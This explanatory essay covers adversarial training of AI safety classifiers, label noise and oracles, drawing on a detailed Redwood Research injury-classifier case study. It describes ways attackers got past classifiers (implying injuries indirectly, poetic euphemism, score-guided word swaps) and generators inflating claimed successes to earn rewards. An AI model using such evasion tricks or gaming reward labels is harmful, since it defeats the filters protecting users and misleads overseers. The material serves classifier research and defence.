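# Who decides the true label when a generator is paid to fool a safety classifier

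## What is a true label, and who can supply one?

A safety classifier is a model that scores text as harmful or safe. Companies use these classifiers to filter the requests users send to language models and the answers the models return. Developers commonly harden a classifier by rewarding a generator, which can be a person or another model, for producing harmful text that the classifier passes as safe. They then train the classifier on what the generator produces.

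The method works only if somebody knows which of the generator's texts are really harmful. Suppose the generator labels a harmless sentence "harmful" and the classifier correctly passes it. The generator is rewarded anyway, and the next version of the classifier learns to block a harmless sentence. Preventing this requires a true label for each text, which is the label that a careful application of the developer's definition of harm would give it. Relying on the generator's own labels is risky because it is rewarded only when it labels a text "harmful".

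### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated chance that the text is harmful. The operator picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. A false negative is a harmful text that scores below the threshold and gets through, and a false positive is a harmless text that scores above it and is blocked. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

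The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that caught almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests.

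Operators can also choose a refusal rate they will tolerate and calibrate the classifier to match it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated several of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. A refusal rate limits false positives, because even if every refusal at 0.1% were a mistake, only one conversation in a thousand would be wrongly refused. It gives no information about false negatives. Counting those means finding the harmful texts among the ones that passed, which requires true labels.

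### The training loop

Adversarial training means repeatedly finding examples that a model gets wrong and training it on them with corrected labels. Each round begins when the generator writes a text, either from scratch or by rewriting a "seed" text. The developer then runs the classifier on it. If the classifier passes the text as safe but the generator labels it harmful, the text is a claimed success. An independent judge then reads the text and labels it. If the judge also labels it harmful, the claimed success becomes a verified success. The developer adds the labelled examples to the training data, retrains the classifier, and runs the generator against the new version, on which some of the old tricks no longer work.

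The labelling step is easy to skip because the loop runs without it. A score takes a fraction of a second and almost no money, while a careful judgement takes time or money. But the two can differ. In early tests described in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), an attacking model earned rewards for more wins against a guardrail (a safety classifier or filter) than manual checks could confirm.

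*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of the loop. Its classifier, called a guard, checks the actions of an AI agent, a model that operates software tools, against rules such as "each transfer must not exceed $500". In each round, an attacking model writes some requests meant to produce violations and others meant to produce permitted actions. An agent that has not seen the rules proposes an action in reply, and the guard decides whether to allow it. The researchers then run the action in an isolated environment, even if the guard would have blocked it, to see what it does. A language model uses that evidence to label the action, and the guard trains on equal numbers of violations and permitted actions.

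After ten rounds, 8.22% of the attacks in the main test got past the guard, compared with 19.63% for the same base model with the same prompt before training. The share of harmless episodes in which the guard blocked something rose from 3.55% to 7.48%. Training had made the guard stricter as well as better at recognizing attacks, and measuring either change required labels from outside the guard.

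### What makes something an oracle

The oracle is whatever the developer treats as the final authority on an example's label. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier trained at Redwood Research to catch injuries in story continuations. It requires an oracle that can judge any new example during training but is too slow or too expensive to run on every example in deployment. If the oracle were fast and cheap enough, the developer could use it as the filter instead of training a classifier.

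The classifier therefore approximates the oracle's judgements with fewer resources, and it can be no sounder than those judgements. Using more resources does not by itself make a classifier an oracle. Cunningham and colleagues run a light classifier on all traffic and send roughly 10% of it to a heavier, more accurate one, but a generator can still look for texts that fool both.

An oracle may also have information that the classifier lacks. In the loop that Shang and colleagues built, the labelling model reads a record of what each action did, whereas the guard has to classify the action before it runs. The researchers also have a program that checks many of the rules exactly. They still train a guard because the program can enforce a rule only if someone has turned it into code and the necessary information exists before the action runs. Many real policies are written in ordinary prose.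 Where a complete check does exist, the researchers have no objection to using it directly.

### The candidates

The easiest person to ask is the example's author, who knows what the example was meant to say and often knows where the harm is hidden. But the author is the generator, with a reward at stake, and readers may miss a meaning that is obvious to the author.

An independent labeller reads the text without that stake or that background. A labeller who already knows what the classifier decided may drift towards its answer and so lose some of that independence. To address this problem, *Persona Guardrail* (2026) withholds the guardrail's decision from its judge model, a model that assigns or checks labels in place of a person. The judge model does receive the conversation and the limits of what the agent may do.

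A panel consists of several labellers and a rule for combining their answers. For example, *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on text classifiers, had five workers score each text and took the median. Panels are good at outvoting one person's mistake, but they are less useful when the definition is unclear, because the vote then depends on who is on the panel.

The owner of a written policy has a different kind of authority. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI wrote a detailed scheme for classifying unwanted content, gave it to outside annotators, and graded them against its own auditors' labels, which it treated as ground truth. The owner can also change the rule. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules to exempt benign uses, the correct label for some texts may have changed even though the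 texts stayed the same.

Judge models are attractive because they can label large volumes of text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, built a Chinese-language safety classifier on 405,007 training examples, far more than most teams could pay people to read carefully. They used four language models to vote on whether a text was safe and a fifth to break ties, so the models were the oracle. In *Persona Guardrail*, the judge model only helps to find the examples that need an oracle. Where judge and guardrail disagree, a separate adjudication settles the label before the example counts in any reported result. A sample of the cases where they agree goes through the same process.

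The last candidate is an inherited label, which is copied from the seed text to the rewritten version without a new check. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) uses inherited labels in its game between generator and classifier, which scores each prediction on a generated text against the label of its seed. A similar method is to use the label that the prompt asked for, so if a model is told to write something harmful, its output is recorded as harmful. Markov and colleagues tried this on a large scale and found that mixing such examples into their training data made the classifier worse. Shang and colleagues instead label the action that the agent actually proposed, because a request designed to cause a violation may lead to a permissible action.

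### Three kinds of doubtful label

Label noise means recorded labels that differ from those that carefully applying the definition would give. People use "noise" for at least three situations, which need different fixes.

Suppose a classifier screens comments on a writing forum for insults. The seed comment is "You are an amateurish writer, and it shows", and its correct label is "insult", but a tired labeller clicks "harmless". This is a slip that nobody, including the labeller, would defend on a second reading.

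Now the generator rewrites the comment as "You write with the confidence of a far better writer." Some readers will hear a jab and others clumsy praise, and both groups can defend their reading under the same definition. This is an ambiguous case, an example on which competent labellers disagree. (What to do when they do is a large question in its own right.)

Finally, the generator changes one word of the original seed to produce "You are an enthusiastic writer, and it shows." The insult has become a compliment. If the record still has the seed's label, that label is now wrong, even though no labeller made a mistake. This loss of the original text's harmful meaning or purpose is called intent drift. The word swap comes from a real example in *TCAB*, which includes an attack program that changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" and so reversed the true sentiment of a text.

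A second labeller will usually catch the slip. On the ambiguous comment, a second labeller may only add another opinion, and a more detailed definition would help instead. For the compliment, somebody has to read the new sentence, because the seed really was an insult and rechecking its label would make the wrong label look correct.

Markov and colleagues handled labelling errors and ambiguous cases separately. They discussed ambiguous cases in regular meetings, where they clarified the definitions and added examples. To find labelling errors, they split the training set in two, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged examples where the model and the label disagreed, then audited a random portion of them. If more than 30% of the audited examples were mislabelled, they had the whole flagged set labelled again. This check is probably weaker on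 adversarial data, because a harmful text that looks safe and a safe text wrongly labelled harmful can produce the same disagreement, and the generator is rewarded for producing both kinds of text.

### Why a label survives a small change to an image

Researchers who attack image classifiers have mostly avoided the labelling problem. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains how. Having people label every attack image is slow and expensive, so researchers start from an image whose label they know, alter it only slightly, and carry the label over. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) puts the idea formally. Let f be the classifier, o the oracle, x′ the original image and x the altered one. The altered image counts as an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance ε of the original and

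f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x).

In words, the classifier labels the original image correctly but mislabels the altered one, even though the oracle gives both the same label. Checking that o(x′) = o(x) would normally require a person to look at the images, but researchers choose ε small enough to make this unnecessary.

The choice of distance measure affects whether an altered image can safely keep the original's label. Goodfellow compares handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. In straight-line distance, a 4 with random noise added is 4.8 from the clean 4, while a 4 and a 9 can be as little as 2.83 apart. A limit loose enough to allow the noise would also allow the 4 to become a 9. If distance is instead the largest change to any single pixel, the noisy 4 is only 0.3 from the clean 4, and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. A limit of 0.3 on that measure allows the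 noise but not a change of digit, so the label is safe to copy.

Text has no such convenient limit. Counting changed words doesn't work, because a single word separates the forum insult from the compliment, and a text can be completely reworded and still mean the same thing. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) distinguishes attackers who may make only undetectable changes from attackers who may change anything as long as they preserve the content. A generator that rewrites text freely works under the looser rule. A program can't tell by measuring a distance whether the content has been preserved, so somebody has to judge each case.

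The wording of the question used to get that judgement also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects to the habit of asking people whether two sentences are "similar", since people may say yes to sentences that differ by only a few words but mean different things. It proposes asking directly whether the meaning was preserved, on a scale from 1 to 5.

When researchers have checked, many attacked texts no longer fit their original labels. *TCAB* collected judgements on 5,581 attacked texts, drawn from abuse detection and from sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), and found that 67.6% kept their original label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people changed individual words to fool a sentiment classifier and succeeded about half the time. Independent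 readers found that only 58% of those successes still carried the original sentiment, against up to 93% for the best automated attack. Free rewriting isn't limited to changing individual words, so there is little reason to expect rewritten texts to keep their original labels more often.

Image researchers run into the same trouble once they drop the limit on how far an image can be altered. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human checks on freely altered images, requires that people give the image the same label before and after the change. Otherwise an attacker could claim success with an image for which the classifier's new answer is also valid. The contest proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) lets attackers submit any unambiguous input. The operator of a safety classifier can't set that condition, because the classifier has to label whatever users send, including the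 forum comment that half its readers take as praise.

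## Why does rewarding a generator for fooling the classifier attract wrong labels?

Even if a labeller is right 98% of the time, most of the labels that an adversarial training loop collects from them can be wrong. The loop collects texts whose label contradicts the classifier's answer, rather than a random sample, and a wrong label often contradicts that answer.

Rewarding a generator for fooling the classifier selects for labelling mistakes and for texts that readers disagree about. Where the scheme rewards low classifier scores, it also pushes the generator towards the mildest text that still counts as harmful. All three effects should get stronger as the classifier improves.

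### Selection

A claimed success is a case where the classifier's label differs from the oracle's. In the crudest loops, the generator itself is the oracle. One of the two labels is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 candidate texts, half of them harmful, and an oracle mislabels 2% of the texts it sees. The classifier passes 95% of harmless texts and 20% of harmful ones. Of the 5,000 harmful texts, it passes 1,000, and the oracle correctly labels 980 of those as harmful, giving 980 real successes. Of the 5,000 harmless texts, it passes 4,750, and the oracle wrongly labels 95 of those as harmful. The loop records 1,075 claimed successes, of which about 9% are mislabelled.

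If the classifier improves until it misses only 1% of harmful text, it passes 50 harmful texts, and the oracle correctly labels 49 of them. Nothing changes for the harmless texts, so 95 are still mislabelled, and they now make up about 66% of the claimed successes.

| Harmful text missed | Real successes | Mislabelled harmless texts | Share mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 980 | 95 | 9% |
| 10% | 490 | 95 | 16% |
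| 5% | 245 | 95 | 28% |
| 2% | 98 | 95 | 49% |
| 1% | 49 | 95 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 95 | 95% |

Let h be the share of candidates that are harmful, m the share of harmful text that the classifier misses, p the share of harmless text that it passes, and e the oracle's error rate. The mislabelled share is then

(1 − h)pe / [(1 − h)pe + hm(1 − e)].

With the numbers used here, wrong labels outnumber right ones once the classifier misses less than about 1.9% of harmful text, which is roughly the oracle's own error rate. The oracle makes 200 mistakes per 10,000 texts in every row, so a developer who checked a random sample of all its labels would find 2% of them wrong and might not be concerned.

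The table assumes that the generator keeps producing equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, but the reward gives it a reason to change the mix. When the classifier misses 20% of harmful text, a harmful text earns the reward 19.6% of the time and a harmless one 1.9% of the time. When the classifier misses 1%, a harmful text earns the reward only 0.98% of the time, so a harmless text earns it about twice as often. If the generator responded by producing nine harmless texts for every harmful one, about 95% of claimed successes would be mislabelled. The incentive is worse if the generator's own label decides the reward, because it could then call every harmless text harmful and be rewarded for 95% of them.

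All these figures assume that the classifier and the oracle err independently, meaning that among harmful texts, and separately among harmless ones, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Real mistakes probably overlap, which can raise or lower the mislabelled share. Both might label a harmless chemistry anecdote "harmful" because it is full of alarming names. The classifier then blocks the text, so it never becomes a claimed success, and the mislabelled share falls. Both might also label a well-disguised threat "harmless", in which case the loop misses a real success and the share rises. The 9% and the 66% show the direction of the effect and are not forecasts for any particular project.

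*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often the recorded label is wrong when language models disagree with it. Four models relabeled examples from four datasets about whether a text is consistent with its source. Where the models' combined answer contradicted the recorded label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either answer. The recorded label was wrong in roughly 28% to 62% of these disagreements, depending on the dataset. Where the models were more than 95% confident, it was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

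That is a problem for any scheme that rewards only confident misses. Ziegler and colleagues let contractors submit an attack on their injury classifier only if it scored below 0.05. If that score is read as a probability, the classifier was more than 95% sure the text was safe. The comparison is loose, though, because nobody wrote the texts in those four datasets to deceive a model, while a skilled attacker causes confident mistakes on purpose.

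*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) provides a closer test. Paid writers received a passage and a target label (the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither), and were asked to write a statement that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. Other people then checked the claimed model errors. In the first round, writers claimed an error on 29.68% of all examples, and checkers confirmed one on 18.33%. In the second round, against a stronger model, those rates fell to 16.59% and 8.07%. The rate of confirmed errors fell by more than half, while the rate of unconfirmed errors fell only from 11.35% to 8.52%. As a result, the confirmed share of claimed errors dropped from 62% to 49%, and it stayed at 49% in the third round.

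This is the pattern we would expect from selection, with real errors becoming scarce faster than doubtful ones. It isn't proof, because the researchers also raised the number of attempts per passage from five to ten after the first round and used more varied passages in the third. Some of the unconfirmed examples were probably ambiguous, so the writers hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

Software benchmarks have the same problem, with automated tests serving as the oracle. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks, each reviewed by three experts before inclusion, in which a model must fix a reported fault in a real program. After progress had slowed, with the best score at about 81%, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task,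 and they found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one set of tests failed any solution that lacked a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. OpenAI did not report a similar review of the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so the audit can't show how much more common the flaws are among failures. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

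### Ambiguity

Even labellers who make no mistakes will disagree about some texts, such as the forum comment "You write with the confidence of a far better writer." *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (Li and Michael, 2022) shows why an adversary tends to choose such texts even when the classifier has nothing left to learn from them.

Write p(y | x) for the share of labellers who give text x the label y, and q(y | x) for the probability that the classifier assigns to that label. The usual penalty for a prediction, called the loss, is −log q(y | x). It is zero if the classifier was certain of the label that the labeller gave, and it grows as the classifier's probability for that label shrinks. In an idealised version of adversarial training, the adversary chooses the collection of texts D with the highest average loss, and the developer adjusts the classifier to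 make that worst case as mild as possible:

minimise over q, maximise over D: the average of −log q(y | x).

Suppose training succeeds completely, so that q equals p on every text. The average loss on a text is then the average of −log p(y | x), which is the entropy of its labels. Entropy measures how uncertain the next labeller's answer is, even to someone who knows exactly how labellers divide. It is zero when they all agree and, with two possible labels, highest when they split evenly. The adversary still tries to maximise the loss, and entropy is the only loss left, so it chooses the texts on which labellers disagree most.

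Li and Michael's correction is to subtract the entropy. The adversary then maximises

the average of −log q(y | x) + log p(y | x),

which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the labellers' answers and the classifier's probabilities. In words, this is the extra loss that arises because the classifier's probabilities differ from the labellers' actual split. If the two match, the KL divergence is zero, however divided the labellers are.

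Two comments show the difference, with loss measured in bits (base-2 logarithms). Labellers split evenly on the comment about confidence, and the classifier gives it a 50% chance of being an insult, so the loss is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit, whichever label comes up. Every labeller calls the other comment, "You are an amateurish writer, and it shows", an insult, but the classifier gives it only a 60% chance of being one, so the loss is −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.74 bits. Both comments get through if the operator blocks only those that score above 0.7.

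An adversary that maximises the loss will submit the comment about confidence, even though the classifier is already exactly right about it. Subtracting the entropy reduces that comment's score from 1 bit to 0 and leaves the plain insult, which the classifier underrated, at 0.74 bits. The adversary will then submit the insult instead.

Most generators are rewarded for getting past a threshold, not for the size of the loss, but the effect is similar. A classifier might give each text a score equal to the share of readers who would call it harmful, with a threshold of 0.5 and one randomly chosen reader supplying each label. A text that 10% of readers would call harmful gets through and is labeled harmful, and so earns the reward, one time in ten. A text that 49% would call harmful also gets through and earns the reward nearly half the time, which is about as often as any text can.

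The correction is hard to apply as written because it requires knowing how labellers would split on every new text. To evaluate their own models, Li and Michael used examples with 100 labels each, which would be too expensive for most training loops. They point out that existing projects use a cruder method with a similar aim, keeping a claimed success only if several validators agree on its label. This removes texts on which labellers are evenly split, including some that the classifier should learn from. If the classifier had given the comment about confidence only a 1% chance of being an insult, the KL divergence would be about 2.3 bits, three times that of the plain insult. An agreement filter would still discard the comment, and Li and Michael's training experiment provides some evidence that such filtering leaves models overconfident on ambiguous text.

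The derivation also assumes that all labellers share one probabilistic way of labelling, so it treats an even split as a sign that each of them could have gone either way, not that two camps hold firm and opposite views. It takes for granted that the developer wants the classifier to reproduce the split. Li and Michael acknowledge these simplifications. A company enforcing a written policy may prefer to rewrite the policy until the disagreement goes away, and a generator that finds ambiguous texts is useful for that.

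Research on faster training offers a way to estimate the part of the loss that learning can't remove, and it takes fewer resources. Some methods save time by training on the examples with the highest loss. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, corrupted 10% of the labels in a dataset and found that such methods overwhelmingly picked the corrupted examples. They instead train a second, smaller model on separate data and subtract its loss from the main model's. If the second model can't predict the label either, the label is probably wrong or ambiguous, and the example drops down the ranking.

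This method would be risky for a safety classifier because it would rank new kinds of attack low. The second model will also fail on attacks missing from its training data. Mindermann and colleagues regard skipping such unusual examples as a benefit because they seldom turn up in ordinary use, but attackers look for them deliberately.

If the entropy argument is right, labellers should agree less about the texts that fool a classifier as it improves. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested something close to this without a generator, using 18 models of varying strength to filter the easy examples out of existing datasets. In the two datasets that recorded five labellers' separate answers for each example, labellers agreed less about the remaining examples when the filtering model was stronger. Because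 the pool of examples was fixed, a change in writers' tactics can't explain the trend. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the remaining examples were ambiguous, mislabelled or just hard enough to catch careless readers, so the result supports selection as much as ambiguity.

A generator can create flawed examples, while a filter can only select from existing ones. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies R-Zero, a system in which one model writes mathematics questions and another attempts each question several times. The question writer gets the highest reward when only half of the attempts agree on an answer. The designers wanted questions of the right difficulty, but a question with a missing condition or contradictory assumptions can also split the answers.

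A judge model assessed 200 questions sampled from each round and found 76.5% valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero also filters its questions before training on them, keeping those with a middling level of agreement, but this lowered the valid share in the fifth round to 27.64%. The system uses the most common answers as its training labels, and *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated accuracy of these labels fell from 79% to 63% during training.

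Invalid mathematics questions and ambiguous texts aren't quite the same, but the incentive to produce them is very similar. Li and colleagues propose checking validity before rewarding difficulty. If more than half of the answering model's attempts report a flaw in the question, the question writer receives a penalty, however evenly the answers would have split.

### Crowding at the boundary

A generator can end up producing ambiguous texts without looking for them, but some instructions push it towards them directly. Redwood Research told the contractors attacking its injury classifier to get the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. The team described most of the resulting examples as rather borderline in a retrospective, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. It blamed its own instructions, saying that of course the contractors had "pushed as close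 to the border of injuriousness as they could".

In a simple example, each text has a harm rating from 0 to 10, and texts rated 5 or higher count as harmful. A reasonably good classifier gives higher scores to more harmful texts. A writer starts with a text rated 8, which the classifier blocks. Softening it to 7 and then to 6 lowers the classifier's score each time. The text still counts as harmful, so each step improves the writer's chances of fooling the classifier. Below 5 the text would no longer count, so the writer does best by stopping at 5, with the least harmful text that qualifies.

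Texts near the line are also the easiest to mislabel. Suppose a reader's impression can be off by up to one point in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. This reader will always recognise a text at 8 as harmful but will label a text at 5.2 harmless 40% of the time. The writer makes mistakes too. If the writer takes a text at 4.6 for a 5.1, the classifier will probably score it lower than a genuine 5.1, so it will look like a better attack. Rewarding the lowest score therefore tends to select drafts whose harm the writer has overestimated.

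The tool that Ziegler and colleagues gave their contractors probably added to this. A contractor could click on a word and see a list of plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would reduce the score. The order did not depend on whether the sentence would still describe an injury. Removing the injury is an effective way to make a sentence look harmless, so a careful contractor presumably had to reject some of the suggestions near the top.

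Inherited labels are another source of error, because a rewritten text can lose some of its harmful meaning without becoming harmless. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that if an attack shifts the true distribution of labels while the recorded labels stay the same, the rate of wrong labels is at least as large as the shift. For example, suppose 90% of readers would call a set of seed comments insults, but only 60% would say the same of the rewrites. If each rewrite keeps a label that some reader gave its seed, at least 30% of the labels will differ from the answer a reader of the rewrite would give. The same reasoning applies to small alterations, so even the image researchers' practice of copying labels can introduce some noise.

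Crowding happens only if softening the harm is the easiest way to lower the score. If the classifier has a blind spot, a writer can use it and leave the harm at 9. Redwood's classifier had blind spots. After the team published its paper, one member used the same tools to write a story continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Finding the example took about 40 minutes, but the contractors had little reason to look for ones like it because they got no credit for severity under their instructions.

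As training removes blind spots like this one, softening should account for a larger share of successful attacks, and the typical one should become milder. Ziegler and colleagues found that attacks on their later classifiers were less egregious. A developer can fairly take that as progress, but the labels on those milder examples are also the least certain.

Redwood Research suggests changing the incentive so that contractors maximise egregiousness. On the ten-point scale, the generator would then look for the most harmful text that the classifier scores below its threshold, instead of the text rated 5 or above that the classifier scores lowest. Its successes would tend to be rated well above 5, where readers seldom disagree and a second reader can easily spot a wrong label. They would also teach the classifier less about borderline text, so the developer would need another source of data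 for that.

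## What happened when people were paid to fool a classifier?

Redwood Research tried to build a story-writing system that would never, as far as anyone could tell, describe somebody getting hurt. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a classifier rejected the proposal if it introduced an injury. Ziegler and colleagues say they chose injuries arbitrarily. They wanted a task simple enough for a large team of non-experts to label, so that they could push reliability further than researchers usually try to.

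### The definition of injury

The team gave its labellers a written definition for judging each snippet, which consisted of the three opening sentences plus the new one. Labellers answered "Yes" if, on "the most natural interpretation of the text", a living person or animal was injured in the new sentence. They also answered "Yes" if the new sentence revealed that an injury already mentioned was worse than the opening suggested. The injury had to have begun by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted. A longer document covered edge cases and gave examples.

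This is fairly precise, but a determined writer can look for a way around every clause. Surge AI, a labelling company that supplied some of the contractors, picked people with a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience. Their first tricks, such as euphemisms and double negatives, failed, but two later ones worked. One was to say that something had to happen to prevent an injury, and then that it didn't happen. For example, Jackie must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. The other was to describe the injury poetically, so that a man looks down at "wine-colored wetness" leaving his body.

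Both tricks leave the injury for the reader to infer. Most readers will infer that the crate crushes Jackie's legs, but the text stops before the crate lands, and the definition requires the injury to have begun. The indirect wording that fools the classifier can therefore also lead two careful labellers to disagree.

### Three kinds of attack

The first attackers wrote snippets from scratch on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once the score fell below 0.05, provided they believed it described an injury, so every submission was a claim to have fooled the classifier. Separate labellers then judged the snippets and agreed that 46% of those in the training set described an injury.

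Next, the team used GPT-3, an early large language model, to paraphrase these snippets. They prompted it to change names and details but preserve any implied injury. The team kept only paraphrases that the classifier passed, collecting 5 to 10 for each original. Human labellers reviewed them all and found an injury in 21%. If the team had copied the originals' labels instead, it would have recorded about 46% of the paraphrases as injurious.

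GPT-3's paraphrasing errors are probably only part of the reason. The team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier passed, and a paraphrase that had lost the injury was likely to pass. This filtering raises the share of paraphrases whose intent has drifted, even when the paraphrasing model is fairly accurate.

For the third kind of attack, contractors started from a snippet that was already injurious and edited it with the word-replacement tool, which also highlighted in yellow the words that most affected the score. The on-screen instructions told contractors to lower the score and said that their own label for the result "should still clearly be a Yes".

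The team asked for clear cases. The contractor could watch the score change while editing, but the screen didn't show how clear the case was, and someone else judged that later.

The paper reproduces one editing session that shows how this could go. At 3:27 p.m., the snippet is about a rescuer who has spotted a possible survivor and had expected to search "over a hundred bodies in that building alone". The classifier scores it 0.67. By 3:50, the rescuer is ready "to go tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies in that fog", hoping to meet a "Lone Wanderer" who smuggled them toward the border, and the score has fallen to 0.002. The snippet still mentions bodies, but it is now hard to tell who died or what is happening.

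| Source of training snippets | Number | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction with a generated last sentence | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written from scratch to fool the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3 paraphrases of those | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

The team also tried to train a language model to write the attacks, with little success.

### How the snippets got their labels

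More than 100 people labelled snippets, though 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. Labellers first had to match the answers of Redwood's staff on ten test snippets, and the staff audited some of their later work. To reduce bias, the team didn't tell labellers where a snippet came from. Labellers could answer "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". When two labels for a snippet conflicted, a staff label took priority. If there wasn't one, the team used the most common answer and broke ties in favour of the more injurious one.

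These rules applied to few snippets, because 89% of the training set had only one label and so had no conflict to resolve. Having only one label would matter far more for the adversarial snippets, about a tenth of the training data the team collected, than for ordinary fan fiction, where most sentences plainly contain no injury. The 11% of snippets with a second label could include nearly all of the adversarial ones or hardly any.

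For training, the team counted "Unsure" as injurious because it wanted a cautious classifier. That is reasonable for a filter, but it means a positive label can record either that a reader saw an injury or that the reader couldn't tell. The paper reports that labellers called 62% of the tool-assisted training rewrites injurious. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a later retrospective by the paper's first author, Daniel Ziegler (posting as dmz, 2022), puts the share labelled positive at 79%. The "Unsure" answers probably account for the difference, in which case about a fifth of the positive labels on these rewrites came from readers who were unsure.

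The clearest improvement came from giving the contractors feedback. When the tool-assisted rewriting began, labellers answered "Yes" to 40% of the results, "Unsure" to 30% and "No" to 30%. The team showed contractors the labels that some of their snippets had received and monitored how often each contractor earned a "Yes", with no credit for an "Unsure". By the end, labellers answered "Yes" to 70%, "Unsure" to 20% and "No" to 10%.

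The early rewrites succeeded 40% of the time if only "Yes" counts, and 70% if "Unsure" counts too. By the end those figures were 70% and 90%, so the feedback helped by either measure. It did less for the snippets labelled "Yes", many of which Ziegler and colleagues still describe as being at the edge of the definition. Writers who got a "Yes" learned that a snippet had crossed the threshold, but not by how much.

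### What the test labels showed

The team took more care with its test data. Two people labelled each snippet, and a more trusted auditor settled their disagreements. The two labellers disagreed on 391 of 100,033 ordinary snippets (0.391%) and on 351 of the adversarial snippets (10.2%), a rate 26 times as high.

The 26-fold difference in disagreement rates may arise because a much larger share of the adversarial snippets contain injuries, rather than because adversarial injuries are harder to judge. Only about 2.4% of the ordinary snippets contained an injury, and labellers presumably seldom disagreed about the rest. If nearly all of the 391 disagreements over ordinary snippets concerned those with at least a hint of injury, there were about 16 disagreements for every 100 injurious snippets. The adversarial figure would be about 12 per 100 if 84% of those snippets were injurious, as in the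 final set of test rewrites. By this estimate, ordinary injuries are at least as contentious as adversarial ones.

The raw rate is still the one to use for planning. A developer with one label per snippet can expect a second reader to dispute about one in ten adversarial labels, compared with one in 256 ordinary labels.

Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling vendor, labellers of the ordinary test snippets had no "Unsure" option. The team then removed the option for the adversarial test snippets too, for consistency. Labellers had to choose between "Yes" and "No", and they marked many borderline snippets "Yes". This probably accounts for much of the difference between the test rewrites, 84% of which counted as injurious, and the training rewrites, 62% of which did. The higher figure is therefore poor evidence that the writers had improved.

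Some of these test rewrites are clever and fair. In one, John says that if he manages to wound a man he will text Sara something about the weather, and in the new sentence he sends a text predicting snow. In another, which the retrospective calls typical, a woman has just slit somebody's throat with some difficulty. In the new sentence, she replies to a companion, "you made it look so damned easy yesterday". Only the word "yesterday" suggests another victim.

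The finding that attacks became milder as the classifier improved is based on one researcher's ratings of ten rewrites aimed at each of four versions of the classifier. The researcher didn't know which version each rewrite targeted, and rated them from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of the greatest severity).

| Classifier under attack | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Trained on fan fiction only | 6.0 |
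| With snippets written from scratch | 6.3 |
| With paraphrases added | 5.5 |
| With tool-assisted rewrites added | 4.6 |

The ratings differ in the direction the boundary argument predicts, but with one rater and forty snippets they are weak evidence. The margin of error on each average is more than a point. If we treat the averages as independent, the first and last versions differ by 1.4 points with a margin of error of about 1.6, so chance could explain the whole difference.

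### Did the training work?

The team couldn't detect any change in performance on ordinary text. At their strict thresholds, the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the test set. But contractors took about twice as long to find each example that fooled the final classifier as they had with the original.

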